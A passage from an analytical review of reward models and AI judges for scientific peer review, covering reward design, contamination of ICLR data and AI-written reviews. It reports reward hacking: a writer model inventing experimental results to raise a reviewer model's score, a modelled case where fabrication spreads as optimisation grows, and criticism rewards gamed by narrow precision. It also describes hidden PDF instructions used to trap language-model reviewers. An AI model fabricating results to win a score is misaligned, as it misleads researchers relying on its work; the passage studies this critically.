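The constant σ sets how close a prediction has to be to the mean rating to earn a high reward. If σ were 1, predicting 5 for the invented Paper A, whose mean rating was 5.75, would earn 0.75, and predicting 3 would earn 0.02.

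Many papers average between 5 and 6, so a model can earn a decent reward by giving them all about the same rating. When Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning without supervised training first, the model's ratings collapsed to around 6. Using fewer papers from the middle of the scale helped only partly. Combining that rebalancing with earlier training on ICLR 2024 reviews solved the problem.

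Rewarding the model for matching human ratings did not improve its written reviews. With rewards only for the rating and the format, a language-model judge gave the reviews 3.96 out of 5 for analytical depth, against 3.99 before reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues therefore added an equally weighted reward for reviews that a second language model preferred to a reference review, and depth rose to 4.18. The full procedure also raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.34 to 0.63 on 472 ICLR 2025 papers. The 0.63 isn't comparable with PaperScorer's 0.48 because Zeng and colleagues chose test papers spread evenly over the rating scale, which are easier to rank.

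Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, used a gentler reward that falls linearly with the error, $1 - |\hat{s}-s|/9$ on a ten-point scale. A prediction of 3 for Paper A still gets 0.69, and moving even a poor guess closer raises the reward. They also paired each submitted paper with its first ratings, the cleanest pairing the archives allow. Their model's reviews scored 0.57 out of 1 overall, compared with 0.49 for their reconstruction of ReviewRL. But both used the same rewards and base model, so Fang and colleagues attribute the improvement to how their model works through a paper, keeping a log of claims to check and questions to settle.

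*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* leaves out ratings because a rating revised after the authors' reply may no longer match the reviewer's original criticisms.

Konan and colleagues also tried to train PaperScorer by reinforcement learning from the decision alone. The model reasoned at length, then answered "Accept" or "Reject", and received a reward of 0.8 for the right answer and 0.2 for the right format. Its accuracy on ICLR papers was 55.0 per cent from page images and 56.1 per cent from text, more than 9 points below the supervised versions. The researchers argue that a single noisy bit per paper is too little information to teach long reasoning.

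The original models' high acceptance rate probably made things worse. With this prompt, they accepted over 99 per cent of the ICLR papers. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same paper and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is "Accept", the decision provides nothing to learn from. At an acceptance rate of 99.5 per cent, only about 4 per cent of groups of eight answers would include a rejection. After training, the text model still accepted 93 per cent of the papers.

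A one-bit reward can work. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* trained its judge with the same algorithm, using a reward of 1 for picking the more cited of two papers and 0 otherwise. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 58.1 to 77.3 per cent. That judge had far more data, and each pair had a clear gap in citations, so noise and the lopsided start seem more likely than the one-bit reward to have caused the problem.

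### Rewarding individual criticisms

A rating says nothing about which of a reviewer's criticisms were right. Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, reward the criticisms themselves. They call a criticism sound if its premises are correct, and substantive if it raises a moderate or serious doubt about one of the paper's main claims or its central evidence. Precision *P* is the share of the model's criticisms that are both. Coverage *C* is the share of the known good criticisms of that paper that the model also makes. The reward is their harmonic mean:

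$$F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

Suppose a paper has six known good criticisms. A review that makes eight points, four of them good, and covers three of the six criticisms earns 0.5. A review with one safe, correct point earns only 0.29, because it misses the other five.

The known criticisms come from 989 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2023. Ryu and colleagues split the human reviews into separate points, had GPT-5.2 write extra reviews, and had GPT-5.4 grade all 23,215 points. By the paper's percentages, GPT-5.4 judged about 12 per cent of the human points sound and substantive, compared with 52 per cent of GPT-5.2's. Nearly three-quarters of the criticisms that the model learned to make were machine-written. GPT-5.4 may favour text from a closely related model, although on 226 points it agreed with three experts about as well as they agreed with one another.

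Removing parts of the reward shows what each part prevents. The figures are percentages, and F1 is averaged over papers, so it can't be calculated from the other two columns.

| Reward used in training | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| No reward for coverage | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| No check for soundness | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| No check for substance | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
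| Precision judged by matches to known criticisms | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |
| Weaker soundness judge | 20.4 | 33.6 | 19.7 |

Without the reward for coverage, the model improved on what was still rewarded, and its precision rose to 65 per cent. But its overall F1 fell below that of all four models of the same size that Ryu and colleagues trained by earlier methods. The reward had therefore risen while the broader quality it was meant to represent fell.

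The last row matters most for anyone building a reward model. The normal soundness judge is a small model trained to copy GPT-5.4. Its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.41 with GPT-5.4's, but that was enough to produce the benefit. When the researchers used the same small model without that training, the correlation was −0.06 and most of the benefit disappeared.

Even with the full reward, the writing became less varied. The words "can you" appeared in none of the criticisms before reinforcement learning and in 72 per cent afterwards. Criticisms with that phrase were more often judged sound, perhaps because a request for evidence contains few claims that could be false. Reviews also more than doubled in length.

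GPT-5.4 labelled the data, taught the soundness judge and graded the final test, so independent checks are important. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader, PaperCritic's F1 was 44.4, compared with 33.3 for the best general model tested. Seven experts each compared PaperCritic's review of one paper with a review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and five preferred PaperCritic's. This is encouraging, but seven papers are too few for a firm conclusion.

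Ryu and colleagues then tested the model, without further training, on other kinds of review. The code test used comments on proposed software changes, the contract test used contracts altered to conflict with the law, and the story test used stories with deliberate flaws.

| Material reviewed | Original model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in *Nature*-family journals, F1 | 22.7 | 26.8 | 58.7 |
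| Code, F1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Contracts, F1 | 13.8 | 8.9 | 20.1 |
| Stories, main flaw found | 78% | 74% | 90% |

Imitating good ICLR criticisms made the model worse at everything except papers, but reinforcement learning more than reversed the losses. Some skill at finding faults evidently carries over to other domains. However, the gains on code and contracts came mostly from covering more of the known problems, and longer comments are more likely to match one. The F1 on code is also still very low, at 10.5.

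### Rewarding a writer for high scores

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a writer model using a reviewer model's ratings as the reward. The reviewer, CycleReviewer, was trained on 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and their reviews. For each paper, it writes several simulated reviews, from the harshest to the kindest, and averages their ratings.

Its mean absolute error was 26.89 per cent lower than that of individual human reviewers, but one person's rating is so noisy that giving every paper the same middling rating would also produce a lower error. If a single ICLR reviewer has a reliability of 0.327, Huang and Zhou's figure, and each reviewer is compared with the average of three others, the error from that constant rating would be about 22 per cent lower than the reviewer's.

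The writer, CycleResearcher, started by imitating 12,696 accepted papers. Weng and colleagues then gave it the reference lists of 4,152 recent machine-learning papers and had it write three papers from each list. CycleReviewer scored all three. The highest-scoring paper $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring paper $y_l$ became a training pair, with the main loss

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

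Here π is the probability that the writer assigns to a paper given the reference list *x*, |*y*| is the paper's length, β sets the scale and γ is the margin by which the better paper should win. Dividing by length stops the writer from gaining just by changing a paper's length. A further term keeps the winning paper's probability high. After each round, the updated writer produced new papers, which CycleReviewer scored.

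Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the writer model invented all its experimental results, and explain that running real experiments would have slowed training. The writer model could therefore raise its score by inventing better numbers. ICLR reviewers generally assume that reported results are honest, so a model trained on their ratings is unlikely to learn to question them.

The finished papers averaged 5.36 in simulated review, compared with 5.24 for human preprints and 5.69 for accepted papers. The model that had supplied the reward also served as the simulated reviewer. Weng and colleagues used human evaluation too, but the comparison with human papers rests on the simulated scores. Because the finished papers contained made-up results, their 0.12-point lead over real preprints is stronger evidence of a weakness in the reviewer than of skill in the writer.

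### What selecting on a noisy score can gain

The simplest way to use a score is to generate *n* candidates and keep the best. Suppose that score *S* and quality *Q* are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is *r*. Then

$$Q = rS + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is independent of the score. Picking the highest score leaves the average of ε at zero, so the expected gain in quality is

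$$E[Q_{\text{picked}}] = r\,E[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)]$$

where the *Z*s are independent standard normal variables. The expected maximum is 1.54 for 10 candidates and 2.51 for 100. For *r*, PaperScorer provides two plausible values. Its score has a correlation of 0.48 with ICLR reviewers' ratings and, in a small sample that Konan and colleagues call preliminary, about 0.25 with later citations.

| Gain in standard deviations | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
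|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| Quality, if *r* = 0.48 | 0.74 | 1.20 |
| Quality, if *r* = 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Improving the judge can raise quality more than adding candidates. Picking the best of ten candidates with a judge whose scores have a 0.48 correlation with quality yields a larger gain than picking the best of a hundred with a correlation of 0.25. The score always overstates the improvement, but under these assumptions, more selection never lowers quality.

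The correlation of 0.48 applies to finished human papers, which range from hopeless to excellent. One AI system's attempts at the same question will probably vary much less in quality. If their quality varies half as much while the judge's errors stay the same size, the correlation drops to 0.26, and the gain from picking the highest-scoring of 100 attempts falls from 1.20 to 0.33.

The clues that the judge relies on may also stop predicting research quality. Among human papers, careful presentation and a long list of experiments usually take effort, and the people who make that effort tend to do better research. A language model can produce both for a worthless idea. Proposals have no results, and experts in SoundnessBench rejected many proposals whose finished papers had scored well. We can't use an archive of human papers to measure how well these clues predict quality in proposals or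 AI-written drafts.

### How quality can fall while the score rises

Reinforcement learning goes further than picking the best of a fixed set, because it changes which drafts the model produces. If training maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, again measured by KL divergence, the optimal model multiplies each draft's original probability by $e^{\lambda S}$, where $S$ is the draft's score, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A weaker penalty means a larger $\lambda$.

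Suppose 1 draft in 100 contains fabricated results, which raise its score by 3 standard deviations and lower its quality by 2. Apart from this effect, score and quality still have a correlation of 0.48.

| λ | Drafts with fabricated results | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 1.01 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 48% | 2.93 | −0.23 |
| 2 | 80% | 4.41 | −0.65 |

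Mild training against the judge's score improves quality, but further training over-optimises the score, and quality falls below where it started. The numbers are invented, but this can happen whenever the judge overrates a rare feature that harms the work. If human papers almost never have that feature, measuring the judge's accuracy on the archive will not reveal the problem.

A developer can check for the problem by having experts who haven't seen the scores rate a sample of the system's own drafts after each round. A hundred ratings would estimate the correlation to within about 0.2, which is enough to detect a drop from 0.48 to zero. The developer can then add those ratings to the training data to cover the kind of paper that the archive lacks.

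### Starting with reviews, then switching to citations

Some researchers use reviews only to get a model started and take the reward from elsewhere. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model supervised training on reviews from a collection of 20,861 papers. They then rewarded it for ratings that matched a paper's later citations. With *c* as the number of citations and *r* now as the model's rating, the reward is

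$$R = 10 - 1.8\left|r - \min\left(10, \frac{c}{5}\right)\right| + 4\cdot\mathbf{1}[c > 150 \text{ and } r \ge 7]$$

A paper with 20 citations has a target of 4, so a rating of 6 earns a reward of 6.4. Any paper with 50 or more citations has a target of 10. The last term adds a bonus of 4 for rating a highly cited paper at least 7.

The test used the 1,000 most cited of 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected but that later appeared elsewhere. ReviewGuard's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.681 after supervised training alone and 0.492 for the human reviewers.

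These results need checking before anyone builds on them. Rasool and colleagues also divide the 1,000 papers into ten groups by citations, and the average human rating barely changes, from 5.32 in the most cited group to 5.06 in the least cited. A correlation of 0.492 would be possible only if individual ratings varied by about a tenth of a point, and ICLR ratings vary far more than that. On the validation papers, ReviewGuard's correlation was just 0.461. The paper also gives 20,861 as the size of both the whole dataset and the supervised training set, although the test papers were reportedly excluded from the training set.

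ReviewGuard gave 10.2 per cent of the high-impact rejected papers a score of 7 or more, compared with 1.8 per cent for human reviewers, but it still scored about nine in ten of them below 7. It also scored the 1,000 test papers almost a point higher on average than people did. This may explain some of the difference, because higher scoring overall brings more papers of every kind up to 7.

The validation correlation was 0.421 with no penalty for drifting from the supervised model, 0.461 with a penalty of 0.1, and 0.398 with a penalty of 0.5. The differences are small, but they fit the expectation that results suffer when the model is optimised too hard or not hard enough.

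*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* trains a judge on pairs of papers labelled by citations, without using review labels. The judge reads only titles and abstracts. The 30-billion-parameter version picked the more cited paper 82.7 per cent of the time, about the same as GPT-5.4 (81.6 per cent). It also picked the ICLR paper with the higher review score in 88.5 per cent of 611 pairs. Human committees agree less often than that on random pairs, so the scores in these pairs were presumably far apart. Still, a developer might get much of the benefit of review scores without training on them.

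The researchers then used the 4-billion-parameter judge to train an idea generator. Given a paper's title and abstract, the generator proposes several follow-up ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s(i,j)$$

where *G* is the number of ideas and *s*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if idea *i* beats idea *j* and 0 otherwise.

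After training, the 30-billion-parameter generator's ideas beat those of its original version 81.5 per cent of the time, according to a majority vote of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. However, the win rate was already 73.0 per cent when the reward came from the same small judge before its citation training. So nearly three-quarters of the improvement over an even split came without any citation training. Much of the improvement may come from the generator learning to write ideas that language models favour. No human experts voted, and nobody carried out the ideas.

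Citations also have faults as a reward. Rasool and colleagues acknowledge that their target isn't adjusted for field, so a strong paper in a small area of theory can have a target of 3 while an ordinary one on language models gets 10. Comparing papers within a field and period removes much of that difference, but not the bias towards popular work. The first success listed in the ReviewGuard paper is MMBench, a test for models that handle images and text, which ICLR reviewers rated 5.25 and which later received 1,618 citations. People cite a benchmark whenever they use it, so a writer rewarded for expected citations would probably learn to propose more benchmarks and fewer careful negative results.

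## Reviews inside pretraining data, and AI text inside reviews

ICLR's papers, reviews and decisions have been on the web for years and may be in a model's training data. Tests that compare a trained reward model with a prompted judge assume that neither model was trained on the test papers, an assumption that may therefore be false.

### What a model may already have seen

Decisions are the most damaging thing to have in a model's pretraining data, because they are the answers to an accept-or-reject test. Reviews are nearly as damaging, because they contain the ratings and the human criticisms to which an AI reviewer's criticisms may be compared in a test.

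SoundnessBench hides a paper's results and asks about its plan, but a model that read the finished paper in pretraining may already know how the experiments turned out.

Signs of a paper's later reception are easier to overlook. A model trained on text about a paper's award, or on hundreds of citations to it, can predict that a conference accepted it even if the decision itself was not in the training data. If the test measures quality by citations, the citations in the training data directly reveal the answer.

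Recognising a paper's title can help a model guess whether the paper was accepted. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 the titles of 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers, 15 from each of four groups. It recognised 10 of the papers chosen for talks, 8 of the other accepted papers, 6 rejected papers and 4 withdrawn ones. A judge that accepted the recognised papers and rejected the rest would have been right on 38 of the 60, or 63 per cent, without reading any of them. General models scored about the same on PaperScorer's test after reading whole papers. But Guo's set has a much larger share of talks than a real conference. On the ordinary acceptances and rejections alone, the same rule would have been right only 57 per cent of the time.

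The effect of remembered decisions is easy to calculate. If a model's true accuracy is *a* and it remembers the outcomes of a fraction *m* of the test papers, its measured accuracy is

$$m + (1-m)a$$

If a model's true accuracy is 65 per cent and it has memorised a tenth of the outcomes, its measured accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.65, or 68.5 per cent. This rise of 3.5 points is larger than PaperScorer's 2.7-point lead over the best general model. Memorising 8 per cent of the outcomes would be enough to produce a 2.7-point rise.

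The formula assumes that the remembered papers are as hard to judge as the others. If they are mostly famous papers, and the model would have judged 90 per cent of them correctly anyway, remembering a tenth of all outcomes raises its accuracy by only 1 percentage point.

PaperScorer's real lead is larger than it looks if outcomes in the general model's training data inflated that model's score, but the lead may not exist if PaperScorer's own base model was trained on the outcomes.

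### A baseline that has read the reviews

Contamination can distort a comparison even if a model has seen nothing about the test papers. If a prompted judge's training text included OpenReview, the model has probably learned what reviewers praise and criticise from the many expert reviews of other papers there. It is therefore probably not a baseline free of expert judgement, even though the developer gave it no review data when building the judge.

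Suppose a judge model would be 57 per cent accurate if it had never read a review, but is 65 per cent accurate because its general training included public reviews. A second model, with the same general training plus training on labelled decisions, reaches 68 per cent. A developer who sees only the last two figures will conclude that expert judgement adds 3 points, when it adds 11. The 3-point difference measures only the effect of the labels, because both models had already learned from the reviews.

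The size of this effect is unknown because most leading developers don't release their training data. To measure it, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the reviews and once without. Prompted judges probably look better in machine learning than they would in a field that keeps its reviews confidential. A good result on ICLR papers is therefore weak evidence that a developer could do without seed data in chemistry.

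The same caution applies to the judge in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. It was trained on citations and its judgments agreed with ICLR's review scores, but its base model's pretraining data may have included some of those reviews.

### Looking for remembered outcomes

Konan and colleagues were most worried about GPT-5.5, whose knowledge cutoff of December 2025 falls after ICLR published its 2025 decisions. They took 200 ICLR papers, half of them accepted, and asked the model in five ways whether it remembered the decision on each one. Given only the title, GPT-5.5 claimed to remember the decision for 30 per cent of the 2025 papers and 7 per cent of the 2026 papers.

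GPT-5.5's answers about the 2025 titles were right 79 per cent of the time, but this may reflect its lean towards "Accept" rather than memory. A model that always answers "Accept" will usually be right if most of the papers it recognises were accepted. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on accepted and rejected papers, removes this advantage. For the ICLR decisions that GPT-5.5 claimed to remember, balanced accuracy was 44 per cent, no better than guessing.

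This makes it unlikely that GPT-5.5 was retrieving decisions, but it doesn't rule out the familiarity trick, because accepting every recognised paper would also give a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent. The researchers' second check tests for it. If familiarity helped, GPT-5.5 should have predicted decisions better for the papers it recognised, but it was right on 58 per cent of the 121 recognised papers and 65 per cent of the 78 it did not recognise.

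This check is limited because only the 2025 decisions fall before the cutoff, and GPT-5.5 failed to recognise only 18 papers from that year. Its accuracy was 57 per cent on the 2025 papers it recognised and 70 per cent on those 18, with a margin of error of about 24 points on the difference. Its true accuracy could therefore still be about 10 points higher on recognised papers.

A third check, in which GPT-5.5 was prompted to write each abstract from its title, provides very little evidence. The average overlap with the real abstracts was at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two abstracts on the same subject would normally share more wording than that, so the model probably declined to write an abstract in most cases.

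Ho and colleagues worried that memory might explain why models approved so many unsound proposals in SoundnessBench. They tested the models whose cutoffs came before the ICLR 2026 submission period on the 2026 proposals alone. The models approved 77.5 per cent of the low-soundness proposals, compared with 73.9 per cent for the full dataset. Masking method names and other identifying phrases changed the approval rates by about 1 point.

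These checks are good evidence that memory didn't cause the over-approval, but they don't show as clearly whether it made the models look slightly better than they are. A model that remembered negative reviews would approve fewer unsound proposals from older rounds, and the 3.6-point difference is in that direction. However, the approval rate also varied between years for other reasons, from 67.2 per cent in 2022 to 79.6 per cent in 2023. Ho and colleagues accept that they can't rule out contamination completely, because ICLR's records are public.

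Asking a model whether it remembers a paper can also give false positives. Guo had Claude Opus 4.6 review 39 decided ICLR 2026 papers. When asked beforehand, it recognised none of them, but in 11 of its reviews it claimed to know the paper. It accepted all 11, including three that ICLR had rejected and one that had been withdrawn. At its acceptance rate on similar papers, it would have accepted about five. Opus 4.6 also claimed to recognise 19 submissions to ICLR 2027, all of which first appeared online at least three months after the model's release. For this model, claims of recognition accompany generous verdicts and are weak evidence of memory.

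Claude Opus 5.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its recognition seems genuine, since it named first authors correctly and recognised none of 20 invented titles. But it accepted 5 of the 14 papers it said it knew in its reviews, as many as expected from its usual habits.

Title probes may also miss things a model remembers only when it reads the paper. Gemini 4 Argon recognised only 1 of the 60 titles, yet its rankings of Guo's set of 40 decided papers had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini may instead be a better judge, or its higher score may be due to chance, since the set is small.

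### Why steady accuracy after the cutoff proves little

Another common test compares a model's accuracy on material from before and after its knowledge cutoff. If accuracy falls after the cutoff, memory may have helped with the older material. GPT-5.5 passes this test, with 61 per cent accuracy on ICLR 2025 papers and 65 per cent on 2026 papers.

However, *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) found that the result depends on how the questions are written. A language model wrote 1,643 questions based on theorems in mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models were tested in both subjects. Their scores did not drop after their cutoffs, and on average were 2.2 points higher on the newer material.

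The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of the same kind of papers. On one set, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on papers published after their training cutoffs. On another, the drops were 0.7 to 2.3 points. The models had evidently absorbed something from the older papers, but their scores on the rewritten questions didn't show it.

So a model may be contaminated even if its performance doesn't drop. This matters for SoundnessBench, where a language model extracted the proposals from the papers, though it kept close to the original wording. A drop doesn't prove contamination either, because a drop on ICLR 2026 papers could come from that year's reset ratings and replaced area chairs rather than from the model no longer being able to rely on memory.

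### Keeping a test clean

Splitting papers by date works only if the developer uses the right date. ICLR publishes its reviews weeks before its decisions, so a cutoff between the two dates keeps out the decisions but not the ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose training cutoff is January 2025, could have been trained on reviews of ICLR 2025 papers, although its self-reports indicated recall of almost none of the decisions.

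To keep the 2025 decisions out of PaperScorer's pretraining data, Konan and colleagues built it on Qwen2.5, the latest Qwen generation that plausibly predates them. The text version did no better on Qwen3 (65 per cent against 66), which is recent enough to have been trained on those decisions. This is reassuring, but the comparison could miss a small amount of memorisation. Papers from 2025 make up about two-fifths of the test set, so memorising a tenth of their outcomes would raise overall accuracy by only about 1.4 points, which is within sampling error.

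Using an older base model is still worthwhile, because later training can revive memorization that seems to have faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) inserted five copies of the test questions from a mathematics benchmark and a programming benchmark near the start of a long training run. By the end of the run, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. After both groups were trained further on practice questions that contained no leaks, the contaminated models scored more than 2 points higher in almost every case.

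After supervised training, the advantage appeared only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, a smaller advantage also appeared on similar benchmarks that had not leaked. A base model could therefore show no sign of memorization when probed and still benefit from leaked outcomes once a developer trains it on review data. The experiment used models with at most 4 billion parameters, and a typical review may not appear online five times.

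The price of an older base model is that it knows less about recent research, which must make novelty harder to judge.

Anonymising papers helps reduce bias, but it does little to stop a model from recognising papers in its training data. If a model can name the first author from the title, removing the author's name doesn't hide their identity. Removing the title as well would help somewhat, but the method and results often identify a paper too.

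Private or newly released reviews provide the cleanest test. Guo had 20 models review ICLR 2027 submissions between 8 and 15 November 2026, with web access turned off. No decisions had been made by then, so the models could not have remembered them. Guo also registered the analysis plans before any decision was public. (Guo gives 16 December as the decision date, a week later than the date in ICLR's author guidelines.)

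Some of the results don't depend on the decisions. For 99 of the submissions, Claude Opus 5.5's rankings correlated at 0.44 with the average rating of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third reviewer's rating. On 119 submissions, two GPT models had correlations of 0.31 and 0.32, compared with 0.14 for the third reviewer. The confidence intervals for these advantages just include zero, but these results are the best evidence so far that prompted judges can rank papers without remembering what happened to them.

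Even a new submission may already have public reviews, because authors often resubmit rejected papers and ICLR publishes its reviews of the papers it rejects. New reviews are unseen only until developers train the next generation of models on them, and a language model may have written those reviews in the first place.

### How much of the archive AI wrote

Estimates of AI-written text in reviews have risen since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but they measure different things. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) studied reviews from ICLR 2024 and from the 2023 meetings of NeurIPS (machine learning), EMNLP (language processing) and CoRL (robot learning). It estimated that language models had written or substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text.

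Their method estimates the AI share of a whole collection without judging any single review. From reference texts, it learns how probable a passage *x* is in human reviews, *P*(*x*), and in AI-written ones, *Q*(*x*). It then finds the share α that makes the observed passages most likely:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \arg\max_{\alpha} \sum_i \log\left[(1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\right]$$

This works well for tracking a trend, but a developer can't use it to decide which reviews to remove from a training set.

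Emi (2025) reported in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21 per cent, were fully AI-generated, and that more than half of all reviews involved AI in some way. These figures come from EditLens, a detector that Pangram sells. As a check, Emi ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it labelled none as fully AI-generated.

That check shows that the detector rarely mistakes ordinary human writing for AI text. It doesn't show whether the detector can tell AI-written reviews from human-written ones that AI polished, because hardly any reviews were polished that way in 2022. The difference matters because the judgement in a polished review may be entirely human. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models in the 2026 round if they disclosed this use and took responsibility for the result.

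*Sem-Detect* (2026) shows how uncertain the 21 per cent estimate is. It introduces a second detector and compares it with EditLens on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers.

| Detector | Fully AI-generated | Human, refined by AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Both detectors flag more than half of the reviews as involving AI. Their estimates of how many reviews AI wrote entirely differ almost fivefold, and nobody knows the true number for these papers.

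Reviews in other sciences also contain AI text. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) finds that AI text became more common in reviews sampled from ICLR and *Nature Communications* between 2022 and 2025. Its detector only distinguishes AI-generated reviews from human ones, so the figures probably understate the use of AI for editing.

### What happened when ICML banned AI for some reviewers

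The best evidence on whether AI use changes scores comes from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised experiment run with the organisers of ICML 2026. One of the conference's two policies banned reviewers from using language models at all. The other let them use the models to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or suggest points for the review.

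Authors were willing to have 16,877 papers reviewed under the looser policy. The researchers moved a random tenth of these papers to the ban.

| | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as human-written | 58.8% | 37.0% |

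The policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. In a second comparison, between reviewers randomly assigned to one policy or the other, average scores differed by 0.002 points on 940 papers with reviews from both groups.

In an anonymous survey of 1,486 people involved in the reviewing, 22.5 per cent of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5 per cent of those under the looser policy reported at least one forbidden use. The true rates may be higher, because the survey was voluntary and left out everyone the organisers had already caught.

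The organisers had hidden instructions in the PDFs for language models to include two unusual phrases in their output. This trap flagged about 1.5 per cent of the reviews written under the ban, and the conference rejected 497 papers by the reviewers responsible. The gap between 1.5 and 22.5 per cent suggests that such traps catch little, since they work only if a reviewer uploads the file and copies the phrases into the review.

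Because so many reviewers broke the rules, the experiment measured the effect of the policy, which is weaker than the effect of AI itself. The ban raised the share of human-written reviews by about 22 percentage points. If the ban affected scores only by changing the amount of AI text in reviews, the effect of AI on an individual review would be four to five times the effect of the policy. Based on the published figures, the policy's effect on the mean score was between −0.02 and +0.05 points, so the effect on a review that switched from human to AI text could be from about −0.1 to +0.2.

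A bias of 0.2 points on a six-point scale would be small but not negligible. Emi found that ICLR reviews with more AI text gave higher scores and concluded that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers. Perhaps some were, but generous reviewers may also be more inclined to use AI. The ICML result suggests that any direct effect of AI use on the average score is modest.

Equal average scores don't rule out a bias that a reward model could learn. If AI assistance added half a point to the scores of polished papers and took half a point off those of rough ones, the mean score and the acceptance rate could stay the same while a model trained on the reviews learned to value polish more. The experiment didn't test for this.

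### Whose taste the labels record

If a share α of the reviews express a language model's judgement, a reward model trained with squared error learns a blend:

$$E[r \mid x] = (1-\alpha)\,h(x) + \alpha\,g(x)$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the average rating that human reviewers would give a paper with content *x*, and *g*(*x*) is the average that language models would give it. If models rate a certain style one point higher than people do, a 21 per cent share adds 0.21 points to every paper written in that style, and a 5 per cent share adds 0.05. An AI system trained against the score may find this bonus easily, because language models probably prefer a style close to their own.

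Averaging several reviews doesn't help much either. If 21 per cent of reviews are AI-generated and they are spread randomly across papers, 61 per cent of papers with four reviews have at least one, and 20 per cent have two or more. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) finds that AI reviewers tend to write reviews that are more alike than human ones. Two AI-generated reviews may therefore agree because of shared preferences, which makes the average look more reliable than it is.

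This could also make the prompted judges in Guo's test on new submissions look better than they are. If language models wrote some of the "human" ratings, a language model would have an unfair advantage over a human reviewer in predicting them.

However, the criticisms in AI reviews vary by model family. In Guo's comparison, doubts about novelty appeared in 46 to 83 per cent of reviews by Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards, but in at most 21 per cent of those by GPT and Gemini models. Objections that claims went beyond the evidence appeared in 50 to 79 per cent of reviews by GPT models and 17 to 33 per cent of those by Gemini models.

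The severity of AI reviews also changes quickly between model versions. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62 per cent of 183 randomly chosen submissions on the accept side, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, rated only 10 per cent that way. If many reviewers relied on Opus 4.6 one year and Opus 5.5 the next, ratings in the archive would fall sharply even if the papers were no worse. The two versions ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on a separate set of 57 papers, so pairing papers from the same year would remove much of this distortion, as it does for changes in the rating scale.

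### Have reviews become worse?

AI text would do less harm to the labels if the reviews were as good as before, and some evidence suggests they are. In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review over several years on six measures: length, number of separate points, number of requests, number of explicit references to sections, figures and the like, how easily authors could act on the criticisms, and how closely the criticisms referred to the paper. They found no consistent decline in the median.

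These measures capture how useful a review looks to authors and editors, but not whether its criticisms are correct or its rating deserved. They may be least informative about AI-written reviews, because language models readily produce long, itemised reviews full of specific requests. A reviewer who had a chatbot write the whole review could score well on most of these measures. A stable median can also hide a growing number of very bad reviews.

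*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes a stronger case for AI. King and Worthington used 124 drafts that university researchers had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts for constructive reviews before journal submission. The service had 134 human reviews of these drafts, and both authors and former journal editors thought highly of the reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts. In one version of the test, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no web access.

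GPT-5.5 then judged which review of each draft was better, and former editors of major journals judged a sample. The AI reviews were rated better on every criterion. They contained no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of that in the human reviews. The researchers also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to guard against an AI judge's preference for AI writing.

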